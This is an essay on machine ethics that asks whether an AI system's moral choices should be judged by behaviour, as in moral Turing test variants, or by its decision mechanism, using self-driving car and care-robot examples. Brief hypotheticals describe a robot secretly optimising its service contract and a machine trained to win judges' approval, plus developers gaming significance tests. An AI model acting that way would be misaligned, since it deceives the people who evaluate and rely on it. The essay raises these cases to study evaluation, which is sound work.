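# Should a machine's moral decisions be judged by what it chooses or by how it chooses?

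## What it means to judge a moral choice by behaviour or by mechanism

Machine ethics studies how machines should act when no person is operating them and their actions can harm or help someone. Self-driving cars are the best-known case. Another is a care robot that has to decide whether to tell an old man's family that he has stopped taking his medicine. Some work in the field concerns what to build into such machines, and some concerns how to judge what they do.

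There are roughly three views on that second matter. Under the matching standard, a machine's moral choice is acceptable if it matches what humans choose given the same input. Under the mechanism standard, acceptability depends on the process that produced the choice. An independent standard tests behaviour against something other than human choices, such as a rule, a principle or a rate of harm.

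Suppose there are two self-driving cars. Car A brakes for any person in its path, while Car B brakes only for people near marked crossings. A test team sends a dummy across a marked crossing in daylight, at night, in rain, at a walk and at a run. Both cars stop every time, as human drivers do there. Then someone steps off the kerb two hundred metres from the nearest crossing, and Car B drives on. Car B is hypothetical, but real software has also treated pedestrians differently away from crosswalks. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 ran software that gave pedestrians away from a crosswalk no "explicit goal", though it might still predict a midblock path from their movement.

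Car B can be condemned on its behaviour alone, because it runs people over between crossings, and one test in the right place would reveal this. But testers may not have seen how the car behaves there, whereas anyone who had read its braking rule could have predicted it. A harder case would be two cars that act alike in every possible situation and differ only inside. Some people think that difference matters too. So there are two separate reasons to care about mechanism, as evidence about untested situations and for its own sake, and an argument for one does not establish the other.

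### Three questions about one car

Most people would say Car B's stop at the crossing was acceptable, because the pedestrian got across and a good driver would have done the same. Someone who judges strictly by mechanism might hesitate, since the rule behind the stop responds to people only in certain places, not to people in general.

The company should not release Car B on ordinary streets, but the same software could well be acceptable on a fenced shuttle route where people can walk only at the crossings. The decision depends on where the car will drive, how often each kind of situation comes up there, and how confident anyone can be about the situations that the testers left out. A single choice, good or bad, does not settle it. Licensing authorities let humans drive knowing that all of them will sometimes choose badly.

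An artificial moral agent would be a machine that makes moral decisions itself rather than only carrying out its designers' decisions. A braking rule gives little reason to think that Car A or Car B is one, and if Car B kills someone, the people who wrote the rule would face the hard questions. Being a moral agent would not make a car's choice right, since human beings are moral agents and some of them drive drunk.

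(Whether people owe a machine moral concern, as they do a dog, is a different question, about how to treat the machine and not about how it acts.)

These questions are easy to confuse, but an answer to one does not settle the others. Showing that a car cannot be a moral agent does not by itself show that none of its choices are acceptable. Nor is a clean test record enough to show that the car is a moral agent, or even that it should be released.

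### Two choices at once

Anyone who adopts one of the three standards chooses whether to examine a machine's behaviour or its mechanism, and whether to compare that with humans or with some other yardstick. The two choices are independent, so there are four combinations.

| | Compared with humans | Compared with another yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Does the car brake where human drivers brake? (matching standard) | Does the car hit fewer people per million miles than a fixed limit allows? (independent standard) |
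| Mechanism | Does the car reach its decision as a careful driver does, by noticing a person and the danger to that person? (mechanism standard) | Does the braking rule cover every person the sensors detect, wherever that person is? (mechanism standard) |

The moral Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine's moral answers from a human's, belongs in the top left cell. Verification, a proposal to design a machine's reasoning so that people can follow it and use it to predict what the machine will do, belongs in the bottom right cell.

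The table is mainly useful for sorting objections. Human drivers speed, look at their phones and misjudge distances, which is an objection to using them as the standard (the left-hand column). It is not an objection to behavioural testing, because testers can keep the same track and dummies and use a different standard. Tests cover only a small share of the situations a car will meet, which is an objection to behavioural testing (the top row) but no reason to think that human drivers are a poor standard. Car B is also a problem for the top row, because it passes at the crossing whether testers compare it with human drivers or with a limit of zero dummies struck.

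A regulator could judge a machine by both its behaviour and its mechanism, for example by requiring a good record on the track and also asking to read the braking rule.

### What counts as a match

Nearly every driver stops for a person on a marked crossing, so "what humans choose" has one answer there, but often it has several. Suppose a man stands at the kerb between crossings, looking at his phone, and 70% of drivers slow down while 30% keep their speed (these are invented figures). What would a machine have to do to match those drivers?

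It could agree with the majority and slow down every time. It would then agree with a randomly chosen driver 70% of the time.

The machine could instead reproduce the spread of human choices by slowing down at random 70% of the time. It would then agree with a randomly chosen driver 58% of the time, since both would slow down in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and both would keep their speed in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%.

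If a share *p* of humans take the majority option and the machine takes it with probability *q*, the rate of agreement is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). With *p* = 0.7, this is 0.3 + 0.4*q*, which rises linearly with *q* and is highest at *q* = 1. Agreement also peaks at *q* = 1 for any other *p* above one half, so a developer who tunes a machine purely for agreement with human answers will get one that always takes the majority option. Because the machine that always slows down never does what 30% of humans do, it agrees with a human driver 70% of the time, while two randomly chosen drivers agree with each other only 58% of the time.

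It is not obvious whether a supporter of the matching standard should want a machine that always slows down for the man at the kerb or one that slows down 70% of the time, as drivers do. The 30% of cases in which drivers don't slow down may reflect a reasonable disagreement about how much caution he calls for. If so, a machine that always slows down quietly settles the disagreement for everybody. Or those drivers may not have been paying attention, in which case a machine that reproduces the spread reproduces the inattention by design. The percentages are the same either way. They also don't show whether 70 drivers in 100 always slow down and 30 never do, or whether every driver slows down seven times in ten. In the first case, a machine that slows down at random 70% of the time matches the population but behaves like no driver in it.

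"Match" can also mean that a judge cannot tell the machine from a human. This idea comes from the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question whether machines can think, which he thought "too meaningless to deserve discussion", with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them typed questions and has to work out which is which. The man tries to cause a wrong answer and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the best-known version, the other player is any person, and the interrogator has to pick out the machine. Turing forecast that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He also granted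 that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a human does. He called this objection "a very strong one" and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play the game well, which implies that passing is much stronger evidence for thinking than failing is against it.

The two machines from the kerb do very differently in a game of this kind. Suppose a judge who knows the 70/30 split and how the machine works sees one choice by the machine and one by a human driver, and must tell them apart. If the machine reproduces the split, the judge can only guess, and is right half the time. If the machine always slows down, the judge is right whenever the human keeps speed (30% of the time) and guesses otherwise, for a success rate of 0.3 + 0.7/2 = 65%. That is below Turing's 70 per cent, which is unrelated to the 70/30 split.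 But if the judge sees answers to five different situations, each with the same split and with independent answers, the human will take the majority side in all five only 17% of the time (0.7⁵), and the judge's success rate rises to about 92%. So the machine with the better agreement score is also easier to identify, and whether it "passes" depends heavily on how many questions the judge may ask.

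Indistinguishability is also an odd moral test because the machine has to pretend to be human. Turing expected a machine in his game to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would give it away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* discusses a machine that refuses on moral grounds to lie, which would fail as soon as the interrogator asked whether it was a machine. The majority and spread senses of "match" avoid this problem because they compare only the choices, not who seems to be making them.

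### Three levels of mechanism

Turing's game also drew an objection based on mechanism. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued that something could use words just as human beings do and have no intelligence at all. His example was a gigantic table that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation. Many people regard this thought experiment as a knockdown argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It is the pure case mentioned earlier, in which all the behaviour is the same and only the mechanism differs. It is less clear whether the argument carries over from intelligence to morality. A pedestrian has an obvious interest in whether a car stops, but a much less obvious one in whether it stopped by calculating or by looking up the answer.

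Turing pointed out that people who watch a machine cannot normally tell whether it contains a random element, because a machine that bases its choices on the digits of π looks just the same. The machine that slows down seven times in ten might be choosing at random or using the digits of π, and people could not tell which from its driving.

"Mechanism" is as loose a word as "match", but a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr can make it more precise. In 1982 he separated three levels at which one can describe anything that processes information. The top level is the goal, meaning the problem the system solves. The middle level is the procedure, meaning the steps and internal representations the system uses to solve it. The bottom level is the physical parts. One of Marr's examples was a cash register. Its goal is addition. Its procedure may be to add the digits from right to left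 and carry, as a child does with a pencil. Its parts may be gears or transistors. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply the same levels to present-day AI in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*.

Car A and Car B differ at the top level, the goal, since Car A aims not to hit people and Car B aims not to hit people near crossings. Two cars with Car A's goal could still differ in procedure. One might first classify an object as a person and then predict where that person will go, while the other brakes for anything solid above a certain size. Either procedure could also run on different chips and cameras. These parts matter mostly for reliability (any procedure will fail if the camera fogs up), and it is hard to see why the brand of chip should make a stop more or less acceptable. Someone who says that the mechanism matters therefore needs to say which level they mean, and will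 usually mean the goal or the procedure.

The word "goal" is ambiguous. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing consciousness in AI systems, equates Marr's top level with the mapping from inputs to outputs. On that reading, a car's goal is just its complete behaviour across all situations, including untested ones, so a question about the goal still belongs in the top row of the table. Ku and colleagues tie the top level of an AI system to its training objective, the quantity that the developers set the system to optimise. The training objective and the resulting behaviour can differ. Suppose engineers train a car not to hit people, using recordings in which every pedestrian is at a crossing. The car has Car A's training objective but may behave like Car B, and an inspector who reads only the objective will notice nothing wrong.

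Still, a system's training objective can help predict where its behaviour will fail. Large language models learn mainly by predicting the next word or piece of a word in a text. McCoy and colleagues reasoned that such models would therefore do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where that should make no difference. In the experiments that Ku and colleagues report, OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, probably because people write "30" more often than "29". When GPT-4 had to decode a simple cipher, it succeeded 51% of the time if the hidden message was a probable sentence and 13% if it was an improbable string of words. A tester who used only lists of thirty letters would have concluded that GPT-4 could count. This resembles the case of Car B, with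 round numbers in place of crossings, except that here the researchers could use what they knew about the system's training to choose which numbers to try.

Behaviour can also be evidence about mechanism, provided that the tester picks cases on which the candidate procedures would give different results. Psychologists have long inferred the mind's procedures from reaction times and patterns of error, and researchers now use similar methods on language models. A single run with a dummy halfway between crossings would distinguish the two cars. But a tester who doesn't suspect that Car B's rule involves crossings has no particular reason to choose that run over one with a dummy in a red coat, a dummy under a bridge, or any of several thousand others.

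## The case for matching human choices: the moral Turing test

Testing a machine's moral choices requires a standard for judging them, and philosophers disagree about which standard to use. A utilitarian judges an act by its consequences, while a follower of Immanuel Kant judges it by the principle behind it, so the two may judge the same choice differently. In *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent*, Allen, Varner and Zinser (2000) considered avoiding this problem by adapting Turing's game so that nobody has to judge whether the choices are right. They discussed three versions and had doubts about each.

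### Talking about morality

The original moral Turing test (MTT) is Turing's imitation game with the judge's questions limited to morality. If judges do no better than chance at identifying the machine, it passes and, by this criterion, is a moral agent.

Suppose the judge in a moral Turing test asks the human and the machine whether a carer should tell an old man's family that he has stopped taking his medicine. One would tell them at once, and the other would talk to the man first. The judge only has to decide which answer sounds like a machine's, so the test doesn't have to settle the disagreement between utilitarians and Kantians about which is right. But a machine can also pass with appalling answers if they sound human. If the human is a bigot, for example, a machine that expresses similar bigotry is likely to pass. Passing is therefore no reason to take the machine's advice, even if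 it makes the machine a moral agent.

Allen, Varner and Zinser worried that this version favours giving reasons over acting well. A Kantian may not mind much, since Kant thought the reasoning behind an act is part of what makes it moral. Most other people would mind, because a kind nurse may be bad at explaining her choices and a con artist can talk convincingly about honesty.

Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, argue against the test by distinguishing attributing morality, which means saying that an act is right or wrong, from performing moral acts. Someone can correctly say that it is good of Mr X to help Mr Y, and never help anybody. A conversation about morality measures only the first ability. This objection is fair for a car or a care robot, but weaker for a chatbot that people ask for advice, because giving answers is what the chatbot does. If a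 woman asks a chatbot whether to report her brother to the police and follows its reply, the reply has moral consequences.

### Comparing what the players did

In the second version, the judge reads pairs of descriptions. Each pair describes one real, morally significant action by a human and one by a machine, and an editor has removed everything that would show which is which. The machine fails if the judge can pick it out more often than chance.

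Thomas and Hussain think this doesn't close the gap, because describing an action is not performing it. But most of their objection fails, because they seem to have the roles wrong. They write as though the machine received the descriptions and had to label them right or wrong, whereas in this version the judge reads them and the machine has actually done what they describe.

The editor still faces a practical problem, because removing every clue to the machine's identity may also remove what a moral judge most needs to know. Suppose a child runs into the road, and the report states that the car began to brake within a tenth of a second. No human driver reacts that fast, so the editor must delete the figure to hide that the driver was a machine. Yet the quick reaction is part of what was good about the car's conduct.

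Allen, Varner and Zinser saw a deeper problem with the test. A judge might recognise the machine because it consistently acts better than a human would. If one of two drivers never broke the speed limit in fifty descriptions, most judges would correctly guess that it was the machine. To pass, the machine would have to fake wrongdoing, much as the machine in Turing's test had to fake mistakes in arithmetic. Results from later experiments with language models fit this worry.

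Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015) conclude in *Issues in robot ethics seen through the lens of a moral Turing test* that being indistinguishable from a human is too low a standard for a machine. Such a machine may be as fallible as a human, and people will probably want more than that from a robot, if only for safety.

### The comparative test

In the third version, the comparative moral Turing test (cMTT), the judge says whether one of the two agents acted less morally than the other, rather than trying to identify the machine. The machine passes if judges do not report it as the less moral one, so a machine that never speeds can pass without imitating human lapses.

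Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson built EthEl, a system that decides when to remind a patient to take medication and when to report a refusal. They proposed assessing such systems with a moral Turing test, in which judges compare the machine with a human. In their 2007 wording, which CogSci Summaries reproduces, the machine passes if judges do not pick it as the less moral of the two "significantly more often than the human".

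The word "significantly" makes the result depend on how many comparisons the judges make. Suppose they compare 20 pairs of decisions and name the machine as the less moral player in 14. If the two players were equally moral, a result at least that bad for the machine would still occur about 6% of the time. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so the difference is not significant and the machine passes. If judges named the machine in 140 of 200 pairs, the rate would still be 70%, but chance would be a very unlikely explanation and the machine would fail. A developer could therefore help a less moral machine pass by running a small test. Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare a cheap new drug with an established one. They set a margin beforehand and require evidence that the new drug is not worse by more than that margin. The cMTT could use the same rule.

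Another difficulty is that counting pairs gives each one equal weight, however serious the failure. Suppose Car B, which brakes only for people near marked crossings, and a human driver each meet 100 pedestrians, 97 at crossings and three elsewhere. At the crossings, Car B stops a little earlier and more smoothly, and judges call the human the less moral driver in 60 pairs and the car in 37. In the other three pairs, the human stops and Car B runs the pedestrian over. That makes 60 pairs against the human and 40 against the car, so Car B passes the test.

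Under a stricter rule, a machine would fail if judges ever rated it below the human. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm describe the cMTT in similar terms, as a way to find out which agent is "unfailingly more moral" across a set of situations. Car B would fail under this rule, but so would nearly every other machine. If the machine and the human are equally good and the judge must always name one as worse, the machine has an even chance of passing each pair and about a one in a thousand chance (0.5¹⁰) of passing ten pairs in a row. So the judges need to be able to answer "no difference", or each pair needs many judges. Someone also has to decide whether a slightly brusque answer to a patient should count as much as a pedestrian's death.

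The judgment also depends on which human the machine is compared with. The same self-driving car may seem responsible compared with a tired driver holding a phone, but careless compared with a driving instructor.

The cMTT loses what made the MTT attractive, because judges need a view about morality to say which of two acts is less moral, and utilitarians and Kantians will again reach different verdicts. Strictly speaking, it also no longer tests matching. The machine's choices can differ from human ones by any amount, provided the judges consider them at least as moral as the human player's. I think people who move from the MTT to the cMTT because a machine might be better than us have accepted that human choices are not the standard.

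### Passing as sufficient

The original test still has defenders. In *The Moral Turing Test*, Bohn (2024) defends the MTT as "a good sufficiency test" for whether an artificial intelligence acts morally. Diane Proudfoot replied the same year in *Turing's Test vs the Moral Turing Test*, and Bohn (2025) answered her with *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test*.

If passing is sufficient but not necessary, we can conclude that a machine that passes acts morally, but we can conclude very little about one that fails. This claim is sensible because a machine can fail the test by being too good or by refusing to pretend that it is human. It also lets a defender of the test accept that some decent agents, such as the tongue-tied nurse, would do badly.

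The claim requires that very few machines that don't act morally pass the test. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one machine in ten acts morally. If all of those pass, but so do 20% of the rest, only 36% of the machines that pass act morally (0.10 out of 0.28). If instead half of the moral machines fail and only 1% of the others pass, the share rises to 85% (0.05 out of 0.059). So a test can miss many moral machines and still be a good sufficiency test. But developers who train their machines to pass will raise the percentage of the other machines that get through.

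A defence of the test as sufficient needs premises along these lines, whoever makes it:

1. People reasonably conclude that someone acts morally once they have seen enough of what that person says and does.
2. They do this without inspecting the person's brain.
3. A machine that passes the MTT has shown its judges as much as a person normally shows.
4. Nobody should demand more evidence from a machine than from a person unless there is a relevant difference between them.
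5. There is no such difference.
6. So a pass is enough to conclude that the machine acts morally.

The third premise is doubtful for any test of ordinary length. People form their opinion of a neighbour over years, often from things she did when she didn't know anyone was looking, and an hour of typed questions provides no comparable evidence. A defender could make the test longer and more varied, but then nobody would have time to run it.

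"Acts morally" is also ambiguous, since it can mean doing acceptable things or doing them for the reasons that make them acceptable. Behaviour is much better evidence for the first than for the second. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, who broadly favour an MTT, call a pass only an early step towards an artificial moral agent. They think someone who makes genuine ethical decisions must be able to choose self-interest over morality, and that a robot can pass without this freedom. Beavers (2011) warned that if the test decided what counts as a moral agent, conscience and intention would no longer be necessary for moral agency, which he thought led to a form of ethical nihilism.

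Proudfoot's earlier paper *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications* (2020) suggests another way to connect passing a test with having the quality it tests for. She argues that Turing took intelligence to be response-dependent. Colour is the usual example, since on one view what makes a tomato red is that it looks red to normal people in daylight. On her reading of Turing, intelligence likewise depends on whether a thing appears intelligent to an average interrogator in the right kind of game. If so, nobody can object that a machine that passes a fair and unrestricted test merely *seems* intelligent.

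There are two obstacles to applying Proudfoot's reading to the MTT. First, the reading concerns a game in which the interrogator may ask about anything, while the MTT allows only questions about morality. Second, and more seriously, average judges can be badly wrong about morality. In a society that approves of slavery, an average judge would find a slave trader's answers decent. Unless the MTT's defender accepts that this judge is right, a pass can only be evidence that a machine acts morally, and the question is how good that evidence is.

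### Judging people from the outside

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm give the most natural reason for treating human-like choices as good evidence that a machine is moral. People decide whether someone is virtuous by watching what she does, so there is no reason to ask more of a robot. They allow that motives, intentions and consciousness may all count, but point out that performance is all anyone can observe, in humans and robots alike.

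This is a version of the argument from other minds. Nobody has direct access to other people's thoughts, but it would be absurd to refuse to judge them at all because of that.

Their own example supports judging by behaviour less than it seems to, though. A woman is generous, they write, "because she acts out of generosity". Acting out of generosity is acting from a motive. Another woman might give the same money to the same hospital in order to be photographed, and people who knew this would not call her generous. They might learn it from her behaviour, if she stopped giving when the photographers stopped coming. So people do judge by behaviour, but much of what they are trying to judge is motive, and the argument supports using behaviour as evidence of motive better than it supports ignoring motive.

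Observed choices are also better evidence about a human than about a machine. A British driving examiner watches a learner for about forty minutes, then licenses her to drive for fifty years. This works fairly well because the examiner already knows a great deal about people. Someone who stops for a pedestrian on a crossing knows what a pedestrian is and will stop for one elsewhere. Forty minutes with Car B would look much the same but wouldn't justify concluding that it will stop elsewhere. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm largely concede this, since they expect that people will always be able to find special cases, outside the setting a system was designed for, in which it fails the MTT.

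Examiners don't inspect learners' brains partly because they wouldn't find out much. With Car B, an engineer could open a file and read the braking rule, though a car that runs on a trained neural network may not have a rule that anyone can read. When we can inspect a machine, the fact that we judge people without inspecting their brains is a weak reason not to do it.

Even if we fully accept the argument from other minds, it does not support *matching*. People who judge a man by his conduct do not ask whether he behaves like everybody else. If everyone else in a town cheats on their taxes and one man pays in full, his neighbours can tell from his behaviour alone that he is honest, although it matches nobody else's.

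### Agency at a chosen level

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders (2004) define a moral agent as any system that is interactive, autonomous and adaptable and can perform actions open to moral assessment. Under this definition, a machine can be a moral agent without consciousness or free will. A system is interactive if it and its surroundings act on each other, autonomous if it can change its own state without directly responding to something outside, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which it changes state.

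Whether a system meets the definition depends on what Floridi and Sanders call a level of abstraction, meaning the set of features that an observer has chosen to describe. A car might record where it has had to brake hard and approach those places more slowly the next time. A neighbour who watches it for a month will say that it learns. An engineer whose description includes the record, and the formula that turns it into a speed, will say that the car applies one fixed rule to a growing table. Each is correct at the level chosen, and on this approach it makes no sense to ask whether the car is *really* adaptable without specifying a level.

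This makes it easier to call a machine a moral agent, but not to call its choices acceptable. A version of Car B that learned from its trips might well count as a moral agent, even though it would still drive into people between crossings.

The approach also doesn't favour behaviour over mechanism as much as one might expect. An observer can choose a level that includes only outward conduct, as the neighbour did, but the engineer's level is just as legitimate. It is also more useful to someone deciding whether to allow the car on public roads, because it shows what the car will do on a street where it has never braked. Human choices are not part of the definition at any level, so the definition cannot support matching them.

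### Fair play

In a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, Turing considered an objection to the idea of intelligent machines. Mathematicians had proved that for certain systems of logic no machine can sort every formula into the provable and the unprovable, so a machine built to do this will sometimes give no answer. A human mathematician, the objector says, would look for new methods and eventually find the answer. Turing replied that "fair play must be given to the machine". Mathematicians also blunder when they try new methods, but people overlook their blunders and give them another chance, while a machine would probably get "no mercy".

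Estrada (2017), in *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots*, turns the remark into the general principle that people should judge a machine by the same standards they use for a human doing the same task. He reads Turing's game as a way to filter out prejudice against machines. On this reading, it is unfair to subject a machine to a hostile interrogation in which an intelligent human would also do badly. Estrada distinguishes fair play from the MTT, which he thinks depends on imitation. Arnold and Scheutz reject the MTT partly because it relies on imitation, and Estrada argues that fair play escapes this objection.

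He is right that the two differ, and this is awkward for the matching standard. A driving examiner checks a learner against a list of faults, not against a sample of other motorists. If the learner later kills someone, a court will ask what she saw, what she intended and whether she had been drinking. Fair play for a car would then mean applying the same list of faults and, as far as they make sense for a car, asking the same questions about what was going on inside it. So the principle of treating machines as we treat each other supports an independent standard for the driving test and some attention to mechanism after a crash. It would support matching only for tasks in which people already judge each other by what most people do.

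Estrada doesn't insist on equal standards everywhere. He notes that people might well hold driverless vehicles to stricter safety standards than human drivers, and that this departure from fair play isn't necessarily unethical or in need of correction. Fair play is useful because it draws attention to people's use of two standards for one task, which they may then have to justify. He thinks human abilities are the wrong comparison for small delivery robots on pavements, and looks instead at the role the robot fills.

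For cars, the justification is that a dangerous habit in Car B's software is shared by every car running it, while a human driver's dangerous habit is limited to that driver. Those cars may also all meet the same unusual situation on the same foggy morning. The argument for a sufficient test has to rule out relevant differences like this one, which has nothing to do with prejudice against machines.

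### Reasons to match humans in particular

The arguments from other minds, levels of abstraction and fair play do not establish what a machine's behaviour should be compared with. Comparing it with human choices therefore needs a separate argument, and there are at least three possible ones.

The first is the problem Allen, Varner and Zinser began with. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, observe that a good chess computer is one that wins chess games, but nobody has a similarly clear task specification for moral behaviour. They set aside whether a machine can be genuinely ethical and ask only how to get it to act *as if* it were a moral agent. If no one can write the specification, human choices are an obvious substitute. They exist in large numbers and cover situations that no rule-writer thought of, and developers can collect them without first settling long-standing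 disputes in ethics.

I find this the best argument for the matching standard, but it matters which human choices the developer collects. People often don't do what they think they should, and most drivers who speed would not defend speeding as a rule for everyone. Allen, Wallach and Smit want behaviour that satisfies "appropriate norms", and Gerdes and Øhrstrøm describe the MTT as asking whether a robot meets the ethical standards that society normally accepts. Neither phrase describes how the average motorist drives. For the man at the kerb, dashboard cameras would record only how many drivers slowed down, but asking the others why they kept their speed could show who reasonably disagreed and who wasn't paying attention. So the difficulty of writing a specification supports matching people's considered judgements much more than matching what they do at the wheel. Even then, the developer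 inherits any mistakes shared by the people questioned.

A second reason is public acceptance. In *The Virtuous Machine*, Berberich and Diepold (2018) argue that a machine is moral for all practical purposes if people who deal with it cannot tell its moral behaviour from a human's. They use "moral" as engineers use "intelligent", to describe what a system does, and leave open whether there is true morality behind it. Part of their argument rests on the uncanny valley, the roboticist Masahiro Mori's idea that people are averse to machines that look almost human. Berberich and Diepold extend this idea from looks to conduct, arguing that people will be unsettled by a robot that seems human but behaves with no moral sense, and will reject it. Such a robot may also be dangerous, because people expect too much of it.

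This favours human-like behaviour specifically, but only for human-like machines. Berberich and Diepold acknowledge that industrial robots and robot vacuum cleaners cause no such unease, since they look and act like machines. Most cars are closer to a vacuum cleaner than to a person. People can also be comfortable with a machine that treats some of them badly, so their acceptance doesn't show that its behaviour is acceptable. Berberich and Diepold recommend that machines learn to behave by imitating moral exemplars, meaning unusually good people, which requires someone to decide who the good people are before any matching begins.

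The third reason, which applies to driving more than to most tasks, is that people rely on each other to behave in familiar ways. Drivers keep a gap that suits how the car in front is likely to brake, and pedestrians step out at a certain junction because drivers there usually give way. A car that brakes hard for everyone standing within a metre of the kerb may be following an admirable rule, but other drivers won't expect it, and one of them will run into the back of it. Human choices matter here, even when they are unwise, because other people base their own choices on them. Some habits are themselves dangerous, though. If drivers in a town pass within a hand's breadth of cyclists, a car that does the same will be predictable to the driver behind but no safer for the cyclist.

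## The case for checking how the decision is made

A self-driving car that passes within a hand's breadth of cyclists, in a town where every driver does the same, could do well in a moral Turing test. Arnold and Scheutz argue in *Against the moral Turing test* (2016) that no version of the test is good enough and that people should check how a machine reaches its decisions instead. They object that the test relies on imitation and gives no access to the machine's moral reasoning. They also object that giving reasons is different from acting, and that an artificial system should meet a higher standard than the test sets.

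### Four objections to the test

Turing could build a test of thinking on imitation because pretending to think may amount to thinking. If a schoolboy pretends to multiply 17 by 24, says 408, and is equally right about every other sum his teacher sets, it is hard to say what he is only pretending to do. (Anyone persuaded by Ned Block's table of stored replies will disagree, hence "may".)

Someone can pretend to be moral without being moral, whereas a schoolboy can't keep getting his sums right without doing something very like arithmetic. A man who hopes to inherit from his aunt can visit her every Sunday, do her shopping and listen to her stories just as a fond nephew would, and still not be a kind man. He has to know what a kind person would do, but he doesn't have to care about his aunt.

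Estrada replies that aligning a machine with human values does not require it to be a genuine moral agent. That seems right, since the aunt gets her shopping whatever her nephew's motive. But she would still want to know his motive, because his visits may stop once he has read the will. Similarly, if developers trained a machine to win the approval of judges, its good conduct in front of judges is weak evidence of what it will do elsewhere. So the objection still matters somewhat even to people who don't care whether a machine is sincere.

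The objection about access concerns reasoning that the judges never see. Suppose two care robots each tell an old man's family that he has stopped taking his medicine. The first reports it because the missed tablets put his life at risk. The second runs software that reports whatever is likely to extend the service contract. The judge reads the same message from both. She can ask each robot for its reasons, but the answer is another output, and the part of the software that writes it may not be the part that made the decision. The robots will act differently when a report would hurt the man but extend the contract.

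Gerdes and Øhrstrøm would say that people have the same difficulty with each other. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, accept this for human pilots. Society assumes that a pilot will not use an aircraft to commit murder, and will break the rules of the air to save a life, because human behaviour is extremely difficult to determine in advance. They argue that autonomous systems are far more transparent, so engineers can build them to meet an ethical requirement instead of assuming that they will meet it.

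Allen, Varner and Zinser were already worried about the gap between giving reasons and acting. An obvious remedy is to give the machine a body. In 1991 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed a version of Turing's test in which a robot has to match what people can do as well as what they can say. In a moral version, judges might watch the robot look after the old man for a week. Arnold and Scheutz are still not satisfied, because a robot that acts like a carer passes by imitation, just as a chatbot does. Its reasoning is also no easier to see.

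Their last objection is that a machine may be capable of more than the test requires. Suppose a car is travelling at 60 km/h on an unlit road, and its laser sensor detects a woman in a dark coat 100 metres ahead, which gives it six seconds to stop. A human driver would see her at 30 metres, with less than two seconds to stop, which is too late. If the car also starts to brake at 30 metres, it passes the MTT because it did what a human would do. It passes the comparative version too, because the human would have done no better, even though the car had time to stop.

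This is a good objection to using human drivers as the standard, but it gives no reason to examine how the car decides. A tester could require the car to stop for anyone its sensors can detect, and check that on a track at night. The real support for the mechanism standard comes from the hidden reasoning and from the part of the imitation objection about what happens after the test.

### What verification asks of a designer

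Arnold and Scheutz call their alternative "verification". It requires the designer to make the system's behaviour transparent, and the system to represent explicitly the norms it bases its decisions on. For the care robot, one norm might be "do not tell the family without the patient's consent unless his life is in danger". That norm would have to be in the software, in a form that someone other than its programmer can find, and the robot's decisions would have to depend on it. An explanation that a separate program wrote afterwards would not meet this requirement.

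An outsider could then read the norms before the robot entered anyone's home, predict from them what it would do if a patient refused his tablets and asked it not to tell anyone, and test the prediction by running that case. A wrong prediction would count against the design even if the robot happened to act well. After a complaint, the outsider could trace which norm produced the decision and ask the designer to answer for it.

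Different people need to know different things about how a system makes decisions. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) says that designers, users and regulators all need assurance, and that the system should be as transparent to each group as that group's needs require. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) suggests that for safety-critical systems, explaining to regulators how the system operates may matter more than explaining single acts to users.

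Many safe machines contain no norms of this kind. The philosopher James Moor distinguished implicit ethical agents, which are safe because of how engineers designed them, from explicit ones, which use ethical knowledge or reasoning in their decisions. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues give an aircraft's autopilot as an example of an implicit agent, and explain that a reader can find moral premises directly in the programming or reasoning of an explicit one. Car A and Car B are both implicit agents, because their braking rules mention people and crossings but not harm or duty.

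In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz argues that implicit ethics will not be enough, because built-in precautions work only in situations the designers thought of. One of his examples is a robot vacuum cleaner that starts up while a cat is sitting on it, causing the cat to leap off and sprain an ankle. Another is a warehouse robot that stops suddenly to avoid a worker, who runs into it because it stopped.

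Scheutz shows that adding more precautions doesn't solve this. Engineers could give a robot a list of forbidden actions, but it might then do nothing, which can also be wrong. They would have to forbid inaction too in some situations and let the robot choose the best action still allowed, but sometimes every action is forbidden. The robot could then take whichever action scores highest on its ordinary measure of success, but that measure may not reflect how badly anyone gets hurt. Even if the engineers add penalties for immoral actions, a robot that should carry a badly wounded man to hospital might call for help and wait because carrying him uses too much energy. Scheutz concludes that robots need to reason with explicit duties, norms and values, at least partly as people do.

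Scheutz's argument is convincing about the precautions, but it is hard to reconcile with verification. He wants explicit reasoning because designers cannot foresee every situation, while verification requires that outsiders can predict the results of that reasoning. This becomes harder the more freely a robot weighs its norms against each other in a new situation. A short list of norms in a fixed order is much easier to predict, though also cruder.

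### Formal verification

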